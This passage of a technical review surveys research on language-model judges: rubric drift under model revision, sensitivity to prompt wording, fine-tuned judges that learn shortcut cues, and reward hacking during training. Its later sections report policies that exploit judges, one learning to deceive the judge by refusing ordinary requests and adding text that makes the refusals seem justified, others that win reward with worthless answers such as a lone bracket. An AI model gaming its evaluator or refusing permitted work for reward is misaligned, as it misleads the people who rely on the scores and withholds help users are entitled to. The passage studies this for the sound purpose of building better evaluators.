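If a capable judge follows its rubric closely, the standard it applies depends on who writes the rubric. Asgari and colleagues gave hand-written rubrics to a model and asked it to look for ambiguities, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. The model revised the rubrics four times without seeing any labeled reports. With the original rubrics, 97.2% of correct reports passed. After four rounds of revision by Opus, 5.6% passed in one run and 11.1% in another. The final pass rate was 5.6% with Haiku's revisions and 63.9% with Sonnet's.

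The rubric for a fictional storage system, for example, began with six checks, including whether the report identified a publicly readable folder of payroll files. Opus added three checks, which required the report to recommend closing the folder, mention missing logs on a second account, and mention a minor gap such as the absence of resource locks. Each addition sounds reasonable for a security report, but all three correct reports for that system failed every new check because none of them contained the new material.

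Revision could also make a rubric too lenient. A second set of rubrics included an open question about whether the report covered every other real weakness in the system. Opus removed the question in nearly every case, and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet turned the question into a list of expected items. The researchers had prepared reports that left out a weakness nobody had planned for, and the original rubrics caught all of these reports. The rubrics Opus revised caught 25.0% of them in one run and 8.3% in the other.

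In both directions, the rubric moved toward the reviser model's default standard for a good report. A learned default can therefore enter the prompt as ordinary text. A second model that faithfully follows the revised rubric will enforce preferences from the first model's weights, and the person who commissioned the revision may see only sensible-looking criteria.

In one experiment, a model tried to repair a rubric it had written by testing it on reports it also wrote. It produced 72 reports with the verdicts they should receive, and a judge agreed with 71 or 72 of those verdicts in every round. The share of real correct reports that passed stayed at 5.6%, because the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard. Revising the rubric once with 36 labeled reports raised that share to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

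To find the checks responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. When a single "No" fails a report, the rule becomes very simple:

share of a check that answered "No" = 1 / (number of checks that answered "No")

All other checks get zero. If two checks fail a flawed report, each gets half a point of credit. If one check fails a correct report, it gets a full point of blame. A check has a "unique catch" if it is the only one to fail a flawed report, so deleting it would let that report through. Over 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

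Letting the model only delete or merge checks prevented the damage on the security reports, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on a set of human-labeled summaries. The researchers also tried a filter on revisions that froze the checks that came from people or from labeled examples. It rejected any other edit that made the rubric miss a flaw only one check had caught, or that made it fail a correct report. The filter kept 9 of 10 drifting series within 5 points of where they had started, but it requires labels and cannot protect against a flaw that the labeled reports don't contain.

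### Finding the relevant lines

A prompt can also contain the right standard among a lot of other text. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave evaluators a profile of a user and asked which of two responses that user would prefer. Each profile combined about 200 statements from one respondent's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, with four statements about style, such as a preference for concise or warm replies. A typical question was whether one should believe in God, and the two responses differed in stance, style or both. Crossing 288 profiles with 24 questions, four kinds of style and six types of comparison gave 165,888 pairs.

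The best evaluator chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given a full profile, and more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant lines. The gap suggests that finding the right line is much harder than applying it, but the second figure is high largely because the researchers kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose the right response after seeing just the relevant lines. This removed most items on which a judge might misread even a short, clear preference. The 25-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much irrelevant text lowers accuracy in ordinary use. The full-profile result is more informative, since it shows that a standard can be present in the prompt, and usable, without determining the verdict.

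The study also compares four prompted judges, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two Skywork reward models of 8 billion parameters each, which their developers had fine-tuned to classify preferences. When given profiles, the Skywork models mostly scored between about 56% and 63%, well below the best prompted judge. They handled preferences about style better than those about values, whereas the larger prompted judges gained more from information about values.

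The comparison does not establish that fine-tuning caused the difference, because the Skywork models are also scalar models that write no reasoning and are probably much smaller than the best prompted judges. Small prompted judges also followed style better than values, so size may account for part of the difference. The comparison does show that adding criteria to a trained evaluator's input does not ensure that it uses them well. It is weaker evidence about a hybrid verifier, whose training includes reading criteria and writing an assessment.

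Ghate and colleagues also tested the evaluators without a profile. The evaluators tended to prefer secular responses, and most preferred long and confident ones, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favored concise replies. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt did not say which mattered more, all six evaluators favored style, by about 33 points on average. The amount of text in the profile does not explain this preference, since style had only four lines against about 200 for values, and the preference remained when the researchers cut the values to four lines as well. When a rubric lists several qualities without ranking them, the judge's weights likewise determine which one takes priority.

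### Changing only the wording

The opposite kind of experiment keeps the meaning of the prompt fixed, so that every change in the verdicts is unwanted. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 general-purpose judges on 880 items with human labels. One instruction asked "Is this statement factually correct?", for example, and its counterpart asked whether the statement was accurate. Each judge answered every item four times, twice under each wording, so the researchers could subtract the judge's own inconsistency:

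agreement lost to rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

When scoring summaries for coherence, Claude Haiku gave the same score 99.8% of the time if the prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time if the prompt was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The table shows averages over the judges that were consistent enough to measure.

| Task | Agreement lost to rewording |
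|---|---|
| Score a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of less than 2 points as too small to matter. Models from the same developer tend to share quirks. After the researchers accounted for this, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness were clearly larger than 2 points.

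Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Larger judges were not reliably more stable. Among three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, none was consistently the best.

A judge's randomness can hide its sensitivity to wording. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability of "Yes" under the first wording and q the probability under the second. Two answers agree across wordings with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average agreement between repeats leaves

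expected loss = (p − q)².

The drop in agreement from repeated prompts to reworded ones can understate the effect of wording when a judge's answers vary between repeats. A judge that always answers "Yes" to one wording and "No" to the other loses 100 points. If its probability of answering "Yes" is 0.7 for one wording and 0.3 for the other, its usual answer still reverses, but the loss is only 16 points. On coherence, Llama3-8B agreed with itself on every repeat and on 66.8% of reworded prompts, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less consistent on both, at 67.0% and 61.6%, but lost only 5.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions where a judge's agreement between repeats was below 90%. The HealthBench reversal rates have no measure of agreement between repeats to compare them with.

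The researchers used a program to check that both wordings allowed the same answers and did not reverse the question, but no person or independent model confirmed that each pair meant the same thing. Some of the loss could come from small differences in meaning, such as a stricter reading of "accurate" than of "correct".

Rewording can also shift a judge's overall strictness, which matters more to anyone who relies on its average scores. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the responses of six models to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The twelve judge prompts shared one definition of harm but varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim assessment or an overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

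The same judge, given the same DeepSeek V3 responses, called between 13.3% and 37.5% of them harmful depending on which of twelve prompts it was given, a difference of 24.2 points. The prompts differed in structure, persona and wording, and wording alone accounted for up to 20.1 points. In the claim-by-claim prompts with a persona, the three wordings gave 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. The first introduced the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and the third as a "seasoned content safety specialist", but other phrases differed too, so we can't tell which words made the judge stricter.

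Random errors would mostly cancel out over 400 responses. A 20-point change in the rate means at least a fifth of the verdicts moved in the same direction. The effect was much smaller for some models, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate varied by only 2.1 points. The ranking of the six models stayed similar overall, but models with close scores often changed places.

Nearly all of the instability came from copyright requests, where the share of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The shared definition described harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. That fits instructions for making a weapon much better than a paraphrase of a song, so the judge had to interpret how the definition applied to copyright. Similarly, the judges in the cloud-security test agreed closely on concrete checks but diverged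 on the scale that did not define a 5.

Zhang had no human labels for the disputed responses, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was right. It does show how easily someone could misread the effect of a new rubric. If a developer rewrites the definition of harm and the measured rate rises by 15 points, the new meaning may have caused the increase, or the phrasing may have made the judge stricter. Testing several wordings of each definition would help separate these causes.

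## Experiments that compare a judge before and after fine-tuning

Rubric experiments on prompted judges don't show how fine-tuning affects a judge's dependence on its prompt. The cleanest test would be to reverse the criteria for the same model before and after training and compare how often its verdicts reverse. Instead, researchers have mostly changed the aspect the judge should assess, the wording of its instruction, a telltale feature of the text under review, or the other criteria on its list.

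### Judges that hardly responded to new instructions

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, raised the issue by examining four early fine-tuned judges: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. All four were built on Meta's LLaMA models and had 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM were each trained on a single prompt template, whereas Prometheus was trained on 1,000 rubrics.

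The researchers rewrote the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to ask about one aspect of a response, such as safety, and compared the results with those from each judge's original prompt. They used HaluEval to test for invented facts, ToxicChat to test for toxic language, and SALAD-Bench to test whether a judge can pick the safer of two responses. The table shows each judge's accuracy.

| Test | Auto-J, original prompt | Auto-J, adapted prompt | Prometheus, original prompt | Prometheus, adapted prompt |
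|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 59.6% | 58.3% | 48.9% | 47.9% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5% | 53.1% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.5% | 63.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |
| ToxicChat | 87.7% | 87.4% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.8% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the adapted prompt was slightly worse than the original. Huang and colleagues concluded that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

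SALAD-Bench is a clear exception, perhaps because its prompt gave Auto-J an explicit standard to follow. For ToxicChat and HaluEval, Auto-J's adapted prompt only named the aspect, "safety" or "factuality". For SALAD-Bench, it defined a response as unsafe if it contains profanity, insults or threats. SALAD-Bench also asked for a choice between two responses instead of a grade, so the definition may not explain the whole gain.

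The unchanged scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change. The comparison also lacks a control, since the researchers ran neither GPT-4 nor the judges' base models with the original prompts. If toxic replies also tend to be poor ones, any judge might do about as well when asked about overall quality. An untuned judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* kept most of its verdicts when the criterion was reversed, so weak dependence on the rubric is not limited to fine-tuned judges.

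Other tests showed more directly that the judges kept the habits they had learned in training. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format even when told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Prometheus, which had learned to grade one response at a time, picked the right result in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test cases when asked to compare two responses directly. It reached 54.2% when it graded each response separately and the researchers compared the grades.

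Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. But examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of JudgeLM's drop.

### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argued that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier" that fits its training data too closely. To support this, they trained three models on the same data. One wrote its verdicts as text, one used the same base model with a classification layer instead of text output, and one was DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller.

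On JudgeLM's test, all three were right 81% to 82% of the time. Their verdicts agreed more with each other (F1 scores of 83 to 85) than with GPT-4's (64 to 65). On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

These results show that the ability to write text added little on these tests, but the judges may still have used their prompts. Models that learn the same labels well should agree on similar cases, however they reach their verdicts. The classifiers also received the same prompt templates as the text-writing judge, and a classifier can learn to use a rubric in its input. Changing the rubric while keeping the answer fixed would have shown whether the judges used it.

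The description fits JudgeLM and PandaLM best, since they were trained on one template and did not change their output when asked to. It is too strong for fine-tuned judges in general. RewardAnything, which was trained on varied principles, improved by more than ten points on principles absent from its training. Mahdavi and colleagues trained their proof judge with one fixed prompt, but it still benefited from new rubrics.

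Later judges are also often more consistent than their base models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six fine-tuned judges by having them compare answers in both orders. On a hard set, with all answers written by one model, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts fell after fine-tuning from 76.5% to 59.2% for Prometheus 2 and from 57.3% to 44.0% for Skywork-Critic. It also fell for both sizes of M-Prometheus and for the larger JudgeLRM.

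After fine-tuning, inconsistency fell in five of the six judges but rose from 68.7% to 75.7% in the 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM. Feng and colleagues suspect that this small model picked up biases from its training data. The five improvements count against the idea that fine-tuning generally makes judges brittle, but they don't show that the judges follow their rubrics, because a judge that ignored its rubric could also give the same verdict in both answer orders.

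### Less sensitivity to wording

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, compared models before and after training them to decide whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used 10,000 pairs of queries and passages with one fixed instruction. Choi then tested the model with ten other wordings of the task.

The models ranked passages by log P(Relevant) − log P(Irrelevant). Choi measured the quality of each ranking with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. The measure of sensitivity was

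sensitivity = standard deviation of nDCG@10 across the ten wordings.

Before training, the smallest model scored from 0.200 to 0.475 depending on the wording. The table shows how sensitivity changed after training with a short instruction or with one that defined relevance in detail.

| Model | Before training | After training with the short instruction | After training with the detailed instruction |
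|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B, neither training instruction produced a change clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two instructions was statistically reliable. A third instruction, which also defined relevance explicitly, differed from the short one by almost the same amount. Gemma showed a weaker difference in the same direction, but Mistral did not.

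After training with the detailed instruction, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.702 to 0.690 when the prompt simply asked whether the passage answered the query, but rose from 0.719 to 0.745 with a much longer prompt. Training may have improved the model's judgment only on prompts that resembled the training instruction. However, the training instructions differed in both length and explicitness, so Choi could not tell which property mattered.

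Lower sensitivity can mean that a judge responds more consistently to different wordings of an instruction, or that it has started to ignore its prompt. All ten wordings had the same meaning, so a judge that ignored them would have a sensitivity of zero. Suppose rewording the instruction changes 20% of a judge's verdicts before training and 5% afterwards. If reversing the instruction's meaning changes 70% of verdicts both before and after training, the judge has become more robust to wording, but if that figure falls to 6% after training, the judge has largely stopped using the instruction.

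A learned default strong enough to outweigh the instruction would produce the second result. Choi did not reverse the instructions and says the results do not identify the mechanism. JudgeSense tested paraphrases on general-purpose judges, and its results cannot distinguish between these explanations either.

How the verdict was read also affected the result. On a product-search task, when Qwen3-8B wrote its answer, its sensitivity rose from 0.0121 before training to 0.0141 or 0.0171 after. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 before training to 0.0119 or 0.0138 after. Nearly all the written answers were valid, so formatting errors do not explain the difference.

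### When one word stops working

Training can also change how a judge responds to one criterion without changing how it responds to another. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training as general assistants. At each stage, the model judged which of two short stories was "more creative" or "better".

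As a basic check, the researchers paired stories with copies whose words were shuffled. A judge passed if it picked the intact story in at least 80% of pairs. Every version passed when prompted to pick the "better" story. When prompted to pick the "more creative" one, both base models passed and every trained version failed. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr picked the shuffled text 87% of the time.

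Changing one word of the prompt still greatly changed Zephyr's verdicts, but when the prompt said "creative", Zephyr no longer chose the stories a user would expect. These were small models with general training, so the result may not carry over to large or specialized judges. But it shows why developers who retrain a judge should retest the criteria that worked before.

### A judge that learned where the reasoning stopped

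A fine-tuned judge can apply a different standard from the one in its prompt and still get a nearly perfect score. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found this with judges that read an AI agent's log and identify the step where the agent went wrong. The test used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each run had 30 steps and one deliberate error.

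The benchmark's creators added each error by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. The log recorded the agent's reasoning only up to and including the error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, therefore gave the right answer in 310 of 311 runs.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on the correct answers, with two training runs for each, and tested them on held-out tasks. They then left the error in place and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible text about the task, so that the reasoning continued to the end.

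| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Accuracy with reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning | 99.7% to 100% | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 64.0% to 68.8% |

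The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the prompted judges lost at most 9. A control experiment suggests that the position of the added text caused the losses. When Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every empty field after the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 1 and 59 points. When they added the same sentence to the steps before the error, the two models they tested lost nothing.

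When the cue moved to the last step, at most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the old stopping point moved there too. The other answers that no longer matched the old stopping point fell on other steps after the error, so the judges depended on the original pattern less directly than by following the cue.

All the judges received the same prompt, an instruction to identify the step with the error. During fine-tuning, looking for the error and looking for the end of the reasoning led to the same answer in almost every run, so training on the labels did little to favor the standard in the prompt over the cue of where the reasoning ended. Xu and Gao did not vary the prompt, so their results do not show whether a warning about this cue would have helped. Training on logs where the reasoning continued after the error would have made the cue less useful.

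Qwen3-8B probably learned more than this one cue, because its accuracy stayed well above its original accuracy after the change. But the inserted errors also had distinctive wording. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found every error in the original logs and 91% of them after the additions. So Qwen3-8B's remaining advantage could come from recognizing that wording instead of checking each step against the rest of the run.

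### Training a judge to keep its criteria separate

Fine-tuning can also make a judge respond more faithfully to each criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for a problem that occurs when a judge assesses several criteria at once. The judge's verdict on one criterion can change because of the others, even though the answer and that criterion stay the same.

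In one example, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when that was the only criterion. When the list also included comprehension and readability, the factual support score fell to 2 and the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4. The judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time on repeated evaluations, so random variation was not the main cause of such changes.

If M(c, R)[r] is the verdict on criterion r for conversation c when the full list is R, a judge without interference satisfies

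M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for every pair of lists R and R′ that contain r. The researchers tested this by comparing single criteria with full lists, comparing shorter and longer lists, changing the order, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

Their training method, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), uses the judge's own assessments of single criteria as a guide. The judge, called the student, first writes an analysis and verdict for every criterion on a list. A program splits this text into separate analyses. A second copy of the model, the teacher, then reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt and computes the probability of every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

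loss = D(student with all criteria, teacher with one criterion) + 0.4 × D(student with all criteria, teacher with all criteria)

D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first term covers the analyses, and the second covers the verdicts and formatting, which keeps the output usable. After each update, the teacher's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly. Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones. It needs no human labels or stronger model.

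The table shows the share of answers for which no verdict changed when the judge saw the criteria together instead of separately. ResearchQA contains scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, while HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria.

| Model | ResearchQA before SARA | ResearchQA after SARA | HealthBench before SARA | HealthBench after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
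| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

This measure is strict because one changed verdict fails the whole answer. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, agreement on individual criteria rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. If seven criteria matched independently at those rates, all seven would match 17% of the time before training and 53% after. The gain from 0.22 to 0.59 therefore reflects a smaller but substantial improvement on each criterion.

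The fine-tuned judge probably still uses its criteria, although ignoring them could also have made it consistent. After training on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B's verdicts on single criteria matched those of the original model 92.5% of the time. In a small sample of its evaluations, its analysis of each criterion also drew less on its analyses of the others. Training seems to have made the judge rely more on the relevant part of the prompt and less on the surrounding criteria. Reversing some criteria would have tested this directly, but the researchers did not do so.

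Much of the benefit came from the training target rather than the algorithm. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on separately written assessments, joined into one list, gave Qwen3-14B an exact-match score of 0.54, compared with 0.52 for SARA. However, it changed somewhat more of the model's original verdicts on single criteria than SARA did, leaving 89.2% unchanged. Training with SARA only on ResearchQA also made Qwen3-14B more consistent on HealthBench and on FLASK, a test of general instruction-following.

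Making a judge more consistent did not always improve its verdicts. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench criteria when it judged them together and 72.9% when it judged them separately. After SARA fine-tuning, guided by the separate assessments, agreement on the full lists fell to 73.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on the full lists rose from 72.6% to 75.5%.

Some criteria also need to be read together. For example, accuracy may take priority over brevity, or a warning may be necessary only if the answer recommends a drug. The paper acknowledges that related criteria can provide useful context, which SARA does not distinguish from harmful interference. A developer who uses such training may need to write each criterion so that it makes sense alone, or put the rules that connect criteria in the code that combines the verdicts.

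## Experiments that train or select answers by the judge's score

If a judge gives high scores to even a rare kind of answer that the rubric should reject, a policy trained on those scores can learn to produce it all the time. A judge can therefore be a poor objective even if it applies its rubric correctly to nearly every ordinary answer.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this problem with verifiers for math. They looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, produced one of these in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so testing a verifier on that model's ordinary answers would show almost nothing about how the verifier treats worthless ones. One fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems. The model it was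 fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate and accepted the bracket on only 13%.

Lyu and colleagues then trained policies on hard problems against both verifiers. The policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three. The verifiers had different prompts, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a judge can get better at judging fixed answers while becoming easier to exploit.

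### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason are harder to exploit. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained with those judges.

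The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A score that is 3 points off earns 0.89, and one that is 9 points off earns 0. An invalid score earns −1.

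Liu and colleagues used these judges to train policies from three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the top score from the judge used to train them, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. In a test with the largest judge, a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

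Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusals seem justified.

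The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini-2.0-flash about 90% of the time in creative writing, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

The table shows how closely the judges agree with the reference judge on fixed answers (100 is perfect and 0 is chance), alongside the results of training.

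| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed answers | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end of training |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end of training |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained only with GRPO | 85.1 | Never became high |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, imitation and then GRPO | 85.9 | Became very high, through deception |
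| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, imitation and then GRPO | 89.3 | Became very high |

Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers poorly predicted the results of training. The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with it almost equally often, but only the one that had imitated its reasoning produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. That smaller judge probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its standard, so the same deceptive answers could get high scores from both.

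### The limits of repair by prompt

Early experiments had produced manipulative text, so Liu and colleagues had already added an instruction to the judge's prompt to check whether an answer was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and to rate any such answer as very poor. They also marked where the answer began and ended. In one case, gpt-oss-120b checked the answer against this rule, found nothing adversarial, and gave it a 9. It still failed to detect the deception after the researchers rearranged the prompt and added rules aimed at this exact pattern.

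Giving the fine-tuned non-reasoning judge rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting it. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each request, and Qwen3-14B received it both during its own training and when it scored the policies. The rubrics raised agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 for the untrained model and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned one.

A prompt can include a rule to penalize deception, but the judge can apply it only if it recognizes deception. That ability comes from its weights, like the ability to count letters in the earlier example of a judge that miscounted the letter p. But the results do not show that retraining would have worked better, because Liu and colleagues did not train a judge on the deceptive answers. The experiments in which the rules failed also tested the prompted judge, gpt-oss-120b. It wrote the rubrics from each request and the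 general evaluation rules, which included the warning about adversarial answers but no examples of the deception. A better prompt or a stronger judge might have caught the pattern.

Even a successful edit would have been shown to work only on answers the policy had already learned to write. The policy could learn to exploit a different flaw in a new training run against the edited prompt.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

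Lyu and colleagues showed that developers can sometimes predict which flaw comes first. A policy can learn a worthless pattern only if it produces the pattern and the judge rewards it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times. The policy will probably exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

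The patterns were too rare to emerge on their own within 300 steps, so the researchers first fine-tuned the policies to produce them at different rates. They then ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, and the policy exploited its judge in 12. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure before training was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most readily was exploited first in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. In six further runs with two planted patterns each, exposure again predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six.

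Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, GRPO as used here gives each accepted answer an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

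Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a program that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most readily, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first in the original runs. The policy switched to another pattern after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The program enforced its rule perfectly, and a rule in the judge's prompt could at best do the same.

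This test used one small policy and a known list of patterns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that also relies on known biases, which the researchers add to rubric judges. Researchers using either approach might not have predicted the strategy that Liu and colleagues found, which emerged after hundreds of training steps.

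A judge can resist these patterns with or without specialized training. xVerify, a small model specialized in checking final answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent general model used as a prompted judge, accepted each on at most 1.5%, so the researchers didn't train a policy against it.

### When the rubric is the problem

A policy can also get high scores for poor answers because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this problem from judge error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and gave both judges the same grading prompt and rubrics. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models reviewed the criteria the judge had newly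 marked as met.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges had the same instructions, so the difference came from the judges themselves.

Neither judge followed those instructions reliably. They were supposed to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it was met, but the most common error, about a third of the 53,447 cases across both subjects, was to accept an answer that satisfied only one part of a two-part criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.

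Better judging did not solve the problem with the rubric. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. The judge mostly followed its prompt here, so editing the rubric is a natural remedy.

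*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests an edit of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a prompted judge and the usual sum of points for separate criteria. They measured coverage (the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria written by physicians). Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

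Adding up points lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras. The proposed alternative, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions and gives credit for a dimension only if all its criteria hold. Suppose a dimension has three criteria of equal weight w, which the policy meets independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under the usual sum, raising any one of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.1w to the expected reward. With grouping, the gain is

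3w × 0.1 × (product of the other two probabilities),

which is 0.054w for an easy criterion and 0.243w for the hard one. The policy now has more reason to work on what it usually gets wrong.

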